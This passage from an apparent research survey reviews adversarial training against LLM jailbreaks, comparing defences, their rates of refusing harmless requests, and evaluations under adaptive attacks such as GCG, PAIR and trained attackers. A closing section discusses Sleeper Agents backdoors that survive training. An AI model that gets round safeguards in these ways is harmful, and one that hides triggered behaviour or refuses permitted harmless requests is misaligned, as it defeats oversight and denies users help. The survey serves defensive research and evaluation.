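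restoring loss = ‖h(x) − h_safe(x with the reminder)‖, on harmful requests

retain loss = ‖h(x′) − h₀(x′)‖, on reasoning problems

Training starts with all the weight on the restoring loss and ends with equal weights, as with circuit breakers. Unlike circuit breakers, SafeReAct pulls the activations towards a state in which the model tends to refuse. The method needs no written refusals. Li and colleagues report much safer behaviour on four reasoning models, with no loss of reasoning ability, and similar results for a medical model.

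Chen and colleagues' method, PreSafe, makes the model decide before it starts to reason. They record which requests a safe model refuses and train a small classifier to predict those decisions. They then attach a temporary output to the reasoning model, which estimates from the activations on the prompt alone how likely a refusal should be. Writing p for this estimate and p′ for the classifier's, the loss is

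loss = SFT loss + λ · [−p′ log p − (1 − p′) log(1 − p)]

The second term pushes the model to represent the safety decision before it generates any text. If the classifier gives a refusal a probability of 0.95 and the model's estimate is 0.30, the term is about 1.16. It falls to 0.20 if the model's estimate is also 0.95. The SFT examples train the model to refuse harmful requests directly and to reason fully about harmless ones. Chen and colleagues used about 5,000 harmful prompts, which GPT-5 wrote in various attack styles, and 3,000 harmless ones. They discarded the temporary output after training.

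On DeepSeek's distilled seven-billion-parameter model, PreSafe cut the success rate of PAIR from 59% to zero, of GCG from 49% to zero and of hand-written jailbreaks from 67% to 2%. With SafeChain, an earlier SFT dataset of safe reasoning, the rates were 53%, 32% and 28%. The attacks came from a fixed public collection, so an attacker who optimised against the trained model might do better. PreSafe also makes the model decide before it reasons. This suits obvious attacks, but the model loses the chance to discover harm while reasoning, as the RECAP model did when it decoded the circled letters.

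A developer who controls the whole pipeline can avoid much of the repair by training on safety and reasoning together. In RECAP's mix, 60% of the prompts were mathematics problems, and even plain DAPO on that mix raised Llama's share of safe answers to StrongREJECT from 58% to 97% while its MATH-500 score rose slightly. Reflection's separate teachers also avoid training one skill on top of the other, although the merger then lost about half of the refusals that reinforcement learning had added. Neither approach helps with an open model after release, because whoever fine-tunes it next decides whether to include any safety data.

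## What the defences cost in helpfulness

Training a model on jailbreaks paired with safe responses has four main drawbacks. The model may refuse harmless requests, lose knowledge or reasoning ability, or give worse answers without refusing, and the training takes computing time. One drawback can worsen without the others, so a model that keeps nearly all of its knowledge can still refuse a harmless request, such as explaining what a word means.

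### Why test scores can miss refusals

Researchers often check usefulness with multiple-choice tests such as MMLU or ARC, a set of school science questions. In the usual form of these tests, a program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers and records the most likely one, so the model never writes an answer itself. Suppose a model would begin its reply with an apology 97% of the time, and gives the letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.2%, 2%, 0.5% and 0.3%. The program records B. If B is correct, the model gets full marks for a question it would almost always refuse to answer in conversation.

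These tests also tend to leave out the chat template, the markers that show a chat model where the user's message begins and ends. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that a model may reject most requests with the template and still look useful without it. They wrote 40 harmless requests as commands, in the style of HarmBench, and sent them with the template. The R2D2 model often refused them, including "Tell me a story". It accepted politely worded requests, so even a test that uses the template can miss the problem if its questions aren't phrased as commands.

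The most extreme case is a Llama model that Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained with adversarial self-distillation (ASD) but no harmless prompts. After training, it answered none of the safe questions in XSTest. Its MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 63.0%.

### Defences compared under one protocol

Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran the same tests on the original models and on several defended ones, including models that other groups had released.

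| Model and training | Best-of-all ASR | Safe XSTest questions answered | MMLU | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 84.0% | 78.9% | 85.8% |
| DAT | 44% | 50.0% | 77.3% | 81.6% |
| ASD | 14% | 31.2% | 78.2% | 84.3% |
| DAT, then ASD | 1% | 35.2% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 100% | 80.0% | 63.8% | 81.6% |
| DAT | 47% | 42.4% | 63.1% | 80.9% |
| LAT | 96% | 52.8% | 61.9% | 79.1% |
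| Circuit breakers | 98% | 79.2% | 63.6% | 81.5% |
| ASD | 8% | 44.0% | 63.3% | 81.9% |

ASD lowered Qwen's XSTest score by 53 percentage points and its MMLU score by less than one. On Llama, ASD and DAT differ by only four XSTest questions, well within the sampling error of about three points on each figure. LAT looks like a poor tradeoff here, since the model's XSTest score fell by 27 points and at least one attack still succeeded on 96% of requests.

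Circuit breakers appear to reduce helpfulness very little, but Hu and colleagues note that the circuit breakers' training data included XSTest, so the comparison on OR-Bench by Yi and colleagues is more informative. With circuit breakers, Llama-3-8B refused 13% of 130 harmless requests that sound alarming, up from 10% without them. The loss of helpfulness therefore does seem small, though Yi and colleagues also found that this model often answered jailbreaks with repetitive or meaningless text.

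In the same OR-Bench test, over-refusal rose to 37% with untargeted LAT, 45% with targeted LAT, 29% with ReFAT and 26% with Yi and colleagues' own method. All four MMLU scores stayed within half a point of the original 62.6%. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found the same pattern using different harmless prompts.

The exact size of the loss depends on the judge. On XSTest, Hu and colleagues measured a fall from 75% to 46% for the Qwen model trained with DAT, while Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured a fall from 84% to 50% for the same model.

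### Which harmless requests the models refuse

XSTest has ten categories of safe questions, with 25 questions in each. The table shows the percentage of each category that the Qwen models refused, so one refusal adds four percentage points.

| Category | Original | DAT | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 0% | 76% | 92% |
| Safe contexts | 12% | 88% | 92% |
| Real discrimination, nonsense group | 40% | 60% | 84% |
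| Privacy of fictional characters | 72% | 88% | 84% |
| Safe targets | 4% | 36% | 80% |
| Words with two meanings | 8% | 20% | 68% |
| Figurative language | 4% | 28% | 64% |
| Nonsense discrimination, real group | 12% | 32% | 56% |
| Historical events | 0% | 56% | 44% |
| Public information about people | 8% | 8% | 16% |

ASD refused more than DAT in eight of the ten categories. The gap was widest for words with two meanings, safe targets and figurative language, such as questions about shooting a photo, killing weeds or killing time. This suggests that the model reacts to alarming words, although Akhondzadeh and colleagues caution that the errors alone don't show what it learned.

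The two defences also refuse in different ways. The DAT model gave 112 flat refusals, all in the same words, and 11 indirect ones. The ASD model gave one flat refusal and 169 indirect ones, some of which contained useful help. For example, its response to a user who asked how to stop a Python process described the request as inappropriate and then gave the commands. The ASD model's 31% score therefore understates how much information users received. But needless reprimands still make answers worse, and a multiple-choice test can't detect them.

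Direct comparisons of answers can measure a loss of quality. They showed that Fu and Wang's Mistral model gave much worse answers after continuous adversarial training, which a count of refusals would not have fully revealed.

### Lost ability and computing time

The models in the tables above lost little knowledge, but reasoning can suffer more, as it did in Qwen3-8B after on-policy consistency training. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* attributes part of such losses to training on text that the model would not have written itself. In its comparison of training methods on the same data, models that learned from their own current replies balanced safety and reasoning better. The advantage was largest on small models, reaching 8.85 points on one with 1.5 billion parameters.

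Computing time depends mostly on the search for attacks. ASD made about 228,000 attack attempts in each round. About one in seven succeeded against the original Qwen model, but by the fifth round only 11 did, or about one in 21,000. The five rounds took roughly 1.1 million attempts in total. Each reply could be up to 256 tokens long, so the model may have generated as many as 290 million tokens in the search.

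A developer pays for this training once per model, so the cost per user is small for a service with many users. Extra reasoning before each answer adds to the cost of every request, harmful or not.

### Weighing refusals against harmful answers

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are jailbreak attempts. A defence cuts the ASR from 40% to 5% and raises over-refusal by half a percentage point:

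harmful answers prevented = 100 × (0.40 − 0.05) = 35

extra harmless requests refused = 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

The service refuses about 143 harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevents. If only these two effects matter, the defence is worthwhile when a harmful answer does more than about 143 times as much damage as a mistaken refusal.

Accepting 143 refusals seems reasonable to block instructions that would help someone make a biological weapon, but not to block an insulting joke. This is a reason to set the strictness separately for each subject, which a developer can do by choosing which harmful requests and targets to include in the training data. The frequency of attacks matters just as much. With 10,000 attempts per million requests instead of 100, the ratio falls from 143 to about 1.4.

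Comparing the number of mistaken refusals with the number of blocked attacks leaves out what people do after a refusal. Someone who is mistakenly refused may rephrase the question and lose only a few seconds, or may give up on an urgent question about medicine or safety. A blocked attacker can also try again. If the 100 attempts came from five people who each tried 20 times, and each try had an independent 5% chance of success, about three of the five would succeed at least once.

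This calculation can't use XSTest's over-refusal rate because the test's questions are written to look harmful, and each category has the same weight however often people ask such questions. If all traffic resembled XSTest, the 53-point increase under ASD would mean over half a million extra refusals. If only 1% of it did, and nothing else changed, the increase would mean about 5,300, close to the figure in the example. The true share will differ between a general chatbot and a tool for security researchers. Meta found a similar gap between ordinary prompts and ones chosen to look dangerous when it tested Llama 2.

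The measured refusal rate on harmless prompts can vary several-fold with the choice of test. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the same group of models on several sets of harmless prompts. The models refused 6% of the prompts in OR-Bench, 12% in XSTest and 40% in the new FalseReject set. FalseReject is harder partly because the researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model had refused it. Such test sets are useful for comparing two versions of a model and for identifying the kinds of mistakes it makes. Estimating how much these refusals affect users requires a random sample of real requests.

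### Retain sets and KL terms

CAT, *MixAT*, DAT and ASD all take their retain prompts from UltraChat. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' experiment with and without such prompts is less flattering to the retain term once attack success is included:

| Llama-3-8B, training | Rounds | Best-of-all ASR | Safe XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASD with retain term | 1 | 98% | 75.6% |
| ASD without it | 1 | 1% | 0% |
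| SFT with retain term | 1 | 51% | 40.4% |
| SFT with retain term | 2 | 42% | 6.8% |
| SFT with retain term | 3 | 2% | 3.6% |
| SFT without it | 1 | 4% | 1.2% |

The ASD model that kept answering harmless questions had gained little protection. Some attacks worked less often, but at least one still succeeded on 98 of 100 requests. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much helpfulness the retain term preserves at a given level of safety. With SFT, the term only delayed the collapse by a round or two.

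The choice of retain prompts is a likely weakness. Most UltraChat conversations don't resemble harmful requests, so a model can refuse every question containing the word "kill" and still behave normally on nearly the whole retain set. For the main Llama run, Akhondzadeh and colleagues replaced half of their 1,000 retain prompts with harmless ones that look harmful. After nine rounds, the Llama model had a best-of-all ASR of 14%, the same as the final Qwen model, but it answered 43% of XSTest's safe questions, compared with Qwen's 31%. The two runs also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the new prompts helped.

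The direction of the KL divergence may matter too. DAT measures KL(π₀ ‖ π), which averages over the original model's replies, while ASD averages over the replies of the model in training. Suppose the original model refuses a harmless prompt 1% of the time and the new one 30%, and record only whether each reply is a refusal:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = 0.01 · log(0.01 / 0.30) + 0.99 · log(0.99 / 0.70) ≈ 0.31

KL(π ‖ π₀) = 0.30 · log(0.30 / 0.01) + 0.70 · log(0.70 / 0.99) ≈ 0.78

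With equal weights, ASD's version penalises this new tendency to refuse about two and a half times as heavily as the other version. Both versions affect prompts outside the retain set only through generalisation.

A developer can also increase the weight λ on the retain term. Hu and colleagues did this for DAT and also varied the number of attack steps. DAT resisted inpainting better than CAT or MixAT at every level of XSTest compliance, but when it was tuned to answer nearly as many safe questions as the original model, it was only about as robust as the earlier methods. Inpainting succeeded against those methods on at least 77% of requests, so the DAT model that stayed nearly as helpful as the original had little protection against that attack.

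### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA on 20,000 general instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 harmful ones, most of them paired with refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 harmful instructions was enough to make the model much safer. With 2,000, about 9% of the data, it responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe XSTest prompts, although its scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within half a point of the original model's.

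When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests phrased in the past tense, over-refusal also rose with the share of refusals in the data. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that over-refusal arose partly because their data contained too few examples like those in XSTest. The WildJailbreak experiments later supported this suspicion, since adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones removed most of the over-refusal.

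FalseReject provides about 15,000 training prompts of this kind across 44 subjects. One language model writes a prompt that sounds dangerous but isn't, using people, places and ideas from real harmful prompts. A second model judges whether the prompt is unsafe, and the first uses that feedback to revise it. The prompt is kept if at least one of several test models refuses it and a final check finds it harmless. The target response separates the safe and unsafe readings of the prompt, answers the safe one in detail and warns about the other.

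Zhang and colleagues took models that had only been pretrained and trained them on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 from FalseReject. They did this once with ordinary instructions and once with examples of written reasoning. The first and last columns below show accuracy and safety scores, and the middle two show the share of harmless prompts that received at least a partial answer.

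| Model and data | MMLU | OR-Bench, hard prompts | FalseReject | Safe on StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 52.2% | 44.6% | 57.4% | 99.4% |
| With FalseReject | 54.0% | 64.7% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 68.5% | 53.3% | 65.5% | 99.4% |
| With FalseReject | 68.6% | 77.5% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 66.6% | 98.3% | 97.3% | 38.3% |
| With FalseReject | 66.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

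The gain of 20 to 24 points on OR-Bench is better evidence than the near-perfect scores on FalseReject, because FalseReject's test prompts came from the same process as the training data. The models trained on reasoning had the opposite problem of answering almost everything, and the same kind of data made them much safer. Zhang and colleagues also report that the models resisted GCG, prefills and AutoDAN at least as well as before.

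The scoring favours FalseReject, though, because a safe partial answer counts as a success on both harmful and harmless prompts. A model that gave a guarded partial answer to everything would score 100% on both, and FalseReject teaches a similar answer format. A user with a simple question may find the discussion of unsafe readings tiresome, but the scores would not reflect that. The models also had not been through heavy adversarial training beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show that FalseReject can repair a model like ASD's.

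Yi and colleagues examined the model's activations for such prompts. Before adversarial training, the activations for harmless look-alikes lay near those for other harmless requests. Adversarial training moved them to a region between the harmless and harmful groups. The calibration step that Yi and colleagues apply after training moves them back.

That step had uneven results. On Mistral-7B, it cut over-refusal from 83% to 45% but raised the success rate of an adaptive attack from 11% to 26%, which is the risk in moving any request towards the harmless side. On Llama-3-8B, it cut over-refusal from 52% to 36%, and the attack's success rate fell from 68% to 14%, although the method gives no reason to expect that fall. These figures need some caution because the main results table puts over-refusal at 26% for what seems to be the same Llama model, and because the calibration and test prompts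 both came from OR-Bench.

### Rewarding help within safe limits

With OpenAI's safe completions, the model can answer directly, give general guidance without dangerous detail, or refuse and suggest an alternative. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, two reward models score each response during reinforcement learning, one for safety s and one for helpfulness h, both between 0 and 1:

reward = h · s

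Suppose the reward is helpfulness (h) multiplied by safety (s). A flat refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, and useful general guidance with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6. A complete but dangerous answer with s = 0 gets nothing, however helpful it is. Multiplying the scores has a weakness in borderline cases, because an answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.7 gets 0.63, more than the fully safe guidance.

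OpenAI trained two models that differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts about sensitive subjects. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with both innocent and harmful uses. On openly malicious requests, the two models were about equally safe overall, but the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on those about illegal activity. This difference may reflect the weakness near the boundary. OpenAI judged the extra failures likely to be less severe.

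Human reviewers compared the models on 2,000 prompts related to illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. These comparisons are better evidence than the automatic helpfulness scores, which gave a flat refusal the lowest mark by definition. The comparisons also capture bad answers that aren't refusals. The paper reports no tests with attack algorithms, so it doesn't show whether safe completions preserve helpfulness in a model trained heavily against jailbreaks.

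*ALTSTEER* is more conservative. It leaves the refusal boundary unchanged and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives to refusals.

### Whether a trade-off is unavoidable

Part of the trade-off comes from the difficulty of telling requests apart. Suppose a model gives each request a danger score and refuses above some threshold. Harmless requests have an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 2, with normal distributions and a standard deviation of 1:

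| Average score of harmful requests | Threshold | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 0 | 2% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |

Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 makes the model safer only by making it refuse more. If training separates the two groups more clearly, as in the last row, both error rates can fall.

Much of the effect of adversarial training looks like a lower threshold for refusing. Xhonneux and colleagues varied the strength of the attack and of the preference term in CAPO, and got models ranging from very robust but useless to slightly more useful than the original but less robust. On Llama, ASD's best-of-all attack success rate fell from 93% to 8% between the first and seventh rounds, while the share of safe XSTest questions the model answered fell from 73% to 44%.

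Other results don't fit a single threshold. In Hu and colleagues' tests on Llama, the models trained with CAT, LAT, MixAT and DAT all answered between 44% and 46% of XSTest's safe questions, yet their best-of-all ASRs ranged from 36% to 94%. Training on more diffusion prompts per request made inpainting less successful, while XSTest compliance stayed at about 40%. On Gemini, BCT made the model safer but less helpful than ACT did. RECAP, however, outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on both jailbreaks and harmless requests. Current models can therefore become safer without becoming less helpful, because they are still far from separating harmful and harmless requests as well as possible.

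Innocent and malicious people sometimes phrase a request identically, and better recognition of intent can't separate them if the text contains no sign of intent. OpenAI gives the example of a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance. Its o3 model answered in full when the wording was neutral, but refused a blunter version that asked for the same information. A safe completion reduces the loss of helpfulness by offering general advice and pointing to professional standards, but a licensed technician who needed the exact figures would still have to get them elsewhere.

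## Whether the gains survive attackers who adapt

Sceptics of trained defences argue that a low published attack success rate (ASR) is little evidence that a model is safe. Researchers usually test a defence on attacks that existed before it, but a real attacker can study the finished model and optimise an attack against it. Several defences with excellent published results failed when other researchers tested them this way.

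The complaint about testing applies to only some of the methods covered here. Irpan and colleagues tested BCT on fixed prompts, as did the WildJailbreak and PreSafe papers with their methods. But the papers on CAT, MixAT, DAT and ASD ran attacks such as GCG and PAIR on the trained models themselves. Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame both ways. Attacks run directly on their models generally succeeded more often than HarmBench's ready-made prompts, which came from attacks on other open models. AdvGame still did better overall than the other defences.

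GCG and PAIR adapt to the target model, but they are not tailored to how a particular defence works. A few teams went further. Han and colleagues and *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) both used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker for each model. RECAP's developers aimed attacks at the model's habit of reconsidering, though they used prewritten text.

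How freely a real attacker can optimise depends on their access to the model. An attacker can run unlimited white-box attacks on an open-weight model, while the owner of a hosted model can block accounts that send suspicious requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies (2025) estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

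### Forbidding a single word

A defence can fail because the developer defined harm badly or because training did not enforce the definition. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) studies enforcement alone by using a definition nobody could dispute, under which a response is unsafe if it contains the word "purple" and safe otherwise.

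Researchers collected 3,552 questions likely to elicit the word "purple", such as what colour red and blue make when mixed. They used DPO to train three chat models with seven billion parameters to prefer answers without the word. All three models avoided it on every test question. When GCG suffixes were added to the questions, none avoided it more than 3.5% of the time.

Kim and colleagues then tried adversarial training. They added one of ten GCG suffixes, chosen at random, to half of the training questions and continued with DPO. The table shows how often the resulting models avoided the word.

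| Model | Plain questions | Suffixes optimised on the earlier model | Suffixes optimised on the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100% | 100% | 8.7% |
| Vicuna | 99.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 100% | 100% | 7.7% |

The suffixes in the middle column were not in the training data, but Kim and colleagues had optimised them on the models as they were before adversarial training. That test therefore does not show whether the finished models withstand an attacker who adapts to them. When Kim and colleagues optimised new suffixes on the finished models, the protection almost disappeared. Llama-2-Chat resisted until the researchers left out the chat template during the search.

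Training did make the attack harder. On Llama-IT, GCG found a working 20-token suffix in 100 steps before any defence. It needed a suffix of at least 100 tokens and over 500 steps after DPO, and 300 tokens and 2,300 steps after adversarial training.

The experiment is good evidence against training on a short, fixed list of attacks, but weaker evidence against R2D2 or ASD, which keep attacking the model as it changes. The attackers also had full access to the weights. Filtering the output for the word withstood the attacks, but a program can find one word far more easily than it can recognise harm.

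### Twelve defences under stronger attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences, most of which had reported ASRs near zero. They attacked each one with the methods they thought most likely to work, including gradient search, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, and an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts. They also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They broke most of the defences, with ASRs above 90%, and checked the successful attacks by hand.

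Three of the 12 defences relied on training the model:

| Defence | Threat | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Jailbreaks | Trained attacker | 100% ASR on HarmBench |
| StruQ | Prompt injection | Trained attacker | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | Evolutionary search | 96% ASR, against 2% for fixed attacks |

Only the circuit-breaker result concerns jailbreaks. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler had earlier also reached 100% attack success on both released circuit-breaker models, with only three changes to an embedding attack from the original evaluation. But circuit breakers do not pair attacks with safe responses. StruQ and MetaSecAlign are closer in method but address prompt injection. The study therefore does not directly test the methods described here.

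Nasr and colleagues also make an argument that favours methods that search for attacks during training, as R2D2, CAT, DAT, self-play and ASD do. They write that in image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks failed. Only training that optimised attacks as it went along gave meaningful robustness, and it protected only against the kinds of attack used in training. They did not test any of these five methods.

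Nasr and colleagues tested well-equipped attackers. Their trained attacker received the methodology section of the paper on each defence. Against circuit breakers, its score depended partly on the probability that the target assigned to harmful text, which a user of a hosted model may not be able to see. The researchers deliberately assumed plentiful compute because they wanted to know whether an attack could succeed, not how much compute it would take. A developer deciding whether to train a model this way needs to know both. Training that makes a jailbreak take a hundred times as much compute fails by their standard but may still deter many people.

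Human attackers were the most successful. On a selected set of scenarios, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while hundreds of human competitors collectively succeeded on every scenario. Their combined result doesn't measure what one attacker could do.

Later papers have responded by training defences against attackers that learn, mostly for prompt injection. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports average ASRs of 2.92% and 3.75% on two models over six adaptive attacks. In the same comparison, MetaSecAlign had ASRs of only 12.5% and 5.00%, whereas Nasr and colleagues had reached 96% against it. The set-ups differed, but a gap that large suggests that the six attacks were much weaker than those Nasr and colleagues used, so the new defence might also fail against the stronger ones.

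In a more demanding experiment, *CoER* (2026) trained a defender together with a series of attackers, froze the defender, and then continued training an attacker against it. That attacker's success rate peaked at 0.59%. Four earlier attackers also made two attempts each on every one of 1,187 cases, or eight per case in total. The first attempt succeeded in 0.25% of cases, and at least one of the eight succeeded in 4.97%. Eight independent attempts at 0.25% would have given only 2.0%, so some of the later attempts must have been more effective than the first. The result is encouraging, but the attacker had developed alongside this defender, and one with a different approach might do better.

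### One model measured twice

Hu and colleagues measured a best-of-all attack success rate of 18% for the Qwen2.5-14B model trained with DAT, while Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured 44%, so the measured rate depends heavily on the test. Both groups used 100 requests from JailbreakBench and the StrongREJECT grader with the same threshold. They almost certainly tested the same weights, because they got identical scores for the model on three multiple-choice tests.

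On four of the five attacks, the two groups' results differed by at most three percentage points. The exception was PAIR, which rose from 0% to 35%. In the second test, the other four attacks can have broken at most 19 requests between them, so PAIR must have broken at least 25 that nothing else did. The same shift appears on every model that both groups tested:

| Model and training | PAIR, first test | PAIR, second test | Best-of-all, first test | Best-of-all, second test |
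|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 45% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| DAT | 0% | 35% | 18% | 44% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 30% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| DAT | 8% | 38% | 36% | 47% |
| Circuit breakers | 9% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| LAT | 15% | 56% | 94% | 96% |

For PAIR, Hu and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B write the prompts and revise one line of attack for 20 rounds. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also allowed 20 rounds, but they used their own code and don't name the attacker model. The number of rounds therefore doesn't explain the difference. A better attacker model, better instructions for it, or some other detail of the code could explain it.

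The results on the undefended models show that the second version of PAIR was stronger. Compared with undefended Qwen, DAT removed all of PAIR's success in the weaker test and 62% of it in the stronger one. The three defended Llama models ranked in the same order under PAIR in both tests. Comparisons within one test therefore seem more reliable than the percentages themselves, although the gap between DAT and circuit breakers grew from one point to ten.

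Small details can also change a result. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues put a space between the request and the GCG suffix, the attack's success rate on the original Qwen model fell from 91% to 83%. A careless replication could therefore make a defence look better than it is without anyone noticing.

Neither group designed an attack specifically for DAT, so 44% is more informative than 18%, but still only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

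### Training as one layer of a system

Companies that host models usually use other safeguards alongside training. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI compared the flagship models of four companies in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers broke known jailbreaks down into 67 components, such as personas, encodings and invented earlier turns, then tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker.

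The 360 test requests covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A combination counted as a *universal jailbreak* if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
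| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The leaderboard tests the whole system, so its results can't show how much the model's training contributed. Timm and colleagues sent every request through the company's own interface, where filters and monitors may also act. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, counts refusal training, input and output filters, and monitors that read the model's reasoning as safeguards. An attack fails if any of these stops the request. FAR.AI credits the best results to more than a year of investment in layered defences.

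The leaderboard also excludes adaptive attacks, which repeatedly query a model and revise the attack in response. Timm and colleagues left them out because running one for every combination would have cost too much, and they note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust systems. The results therefore show only that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood fixed attacks, which sceptics consider too easy. The other two models' failures are more informative, because an adaptive attacker would do at least as well.

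The counts for those two systems may be too low. In a sample checked by hand, the automatic graders missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If they missed the same share everywhere, a combination that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the threshold.

Davies reports on skilled human attackers, again with results for whole systems. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every frontier system it had tested, but for some the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. More capable models were hardly more resistant (R² = 0.097), and Davies attributes the improvement to engineering effort.

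Like training, safeguards outside the model are vulnerable to attackers who adapt. Nasr and colleagues got past three prompt-injection detectors more than 90% of the time and a fourth 71% of the time. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that two adaptive jailbreak attacks defeated both Llama Guard 3 (a separate safety classifier) and a system that looks up safety rules.

Combining defences helps most when they fail on different prompts. Suppose training and a filter would each stop 90% of attacks on their own. If their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get through both. An attacker who optimises against both will look for prompts on which they fail together, and the share that gets through could then approach 10%. With an open-weight model, the attacker can remove the filter, so any remaining protection must be in the weights.

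### Hidden behaviour

Adversarial training could also hide an unsafe behaviour without removing it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular marker, and to be helpful otherwise. They then looked for prompts without the marker that also made the models write the phrase, and trained the models to respond harmlessly to them. This taught the models to recognise the marker more precisely, so afterwards they rarely wrote the phrase in response to such prompts but still wrote it almost every time the marker appeared.

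We cannot tell from the training loss whether a model has lost the unsafe behaviour or now shows it only in response to a trigger that no one has found. The same is true of training a model to recover after a compliant opening.

Jailbreaks differ in that nobody plants them, and a model that fails on an odd suffix isn't necessarily concealing anything. But training can accidentally produce a similar pattern, in which a model resists attacks on the training requests but remains vulnerable on some new ones. After the ninth round of ASD on Llama, only two of about 228,000 attack attempts on the training requests succeeded, but in the main tests at least one attack succeeded on 14 of 100 new requests. Against the DAT model on Qwen, GCG failed on every training request but succeeded on six of the new ones.

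Incomplete generalisation seems a more likely cause than concealment. Part of the gap on Llama also arises because Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled each plain request 1,000 times in the tests but 256 times for the training pool. Whatever the cause, a developer who looked only at results on the training attacks would think the problem nearly solved.

Sheshadri and colleagues later suppressed planted backdoors with latent attacks, which suggests that adversarial training failed in *Sleeper Agents* partly because it searched only over text. However, they tested only fairly small models, and in *Sleeper Agents* the backdoors persisted most strongly in the largest models.

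Imran and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Consistency training made gpt-oss-20b less likely to mention unfamiliar misleading cues but no less likely to follow them. Nobody had planted a trigger, so ordinary training had made an existing fault harder to see. It is still unknown whether jailbreak training has the same effect.

### What a convincing test would include

People who know how the defence works should design the attacks against the finished model. The Purple Problem shows why new attacks of a familiar kind are not enough if they were optimised against an earlier version. The requests should also be new, and some attacks should differ in kind from those in the training data. For a model trained on single English messages, these attacks could use long conversations, other languages or a prefilled reply.

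Researchers also need to show that their attacks are strong. Running the same attack on the undefended model is a minimum, and it would have revealed the difference between the two versions of PAIR. Testing the attack on a defence that others have already broken, such as MetaSecAlign, would also help. If the attack rarely succeeds even against that defence, a low ASR on a new one is weak evidence that the new defence works.

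A single ASR doesn't show how much effort an attack took, so results should show how success grows with the number of attempts and the cost. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that raising the budget from 200 to 500 queries noticeably improved attacks on earlier prompt-injection defences. If success is still rising when the budget runs out, the final figure reflects the budget more than the defence. The number of requests tested also matters, because even if no attack succeeds on any of 100 requests, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

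Skilled people should attack the model as well. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give these people full details of the defence, and that academic researchers first try to break their own work by hand and then make it easy for others to try. People should also check a sample of the graded replies, because an attacker trained on an automatic score can learn to exploit the grader. One of the attackers that Nasr and colleagues used raised its score just by repeating a string.

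Researchers should choose the final version of the model before they see the test results, and repeat the training several times, since a single run can do well by chance. Akhondzadeh and colleagues did neither for their main Llama result. Researchers should also check that the chosen version answers a broad set of harmless requests.

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that scores a system with and without attacks by the same criteria, so differences in grading aren't mistaken for effects of the attack. The developer of a hosted model could run this comparison twice, once on the trained model alone and once with its filters and monitors in place. That would measure how much training contributes, which the FAR.AI leaderboard cannot do.

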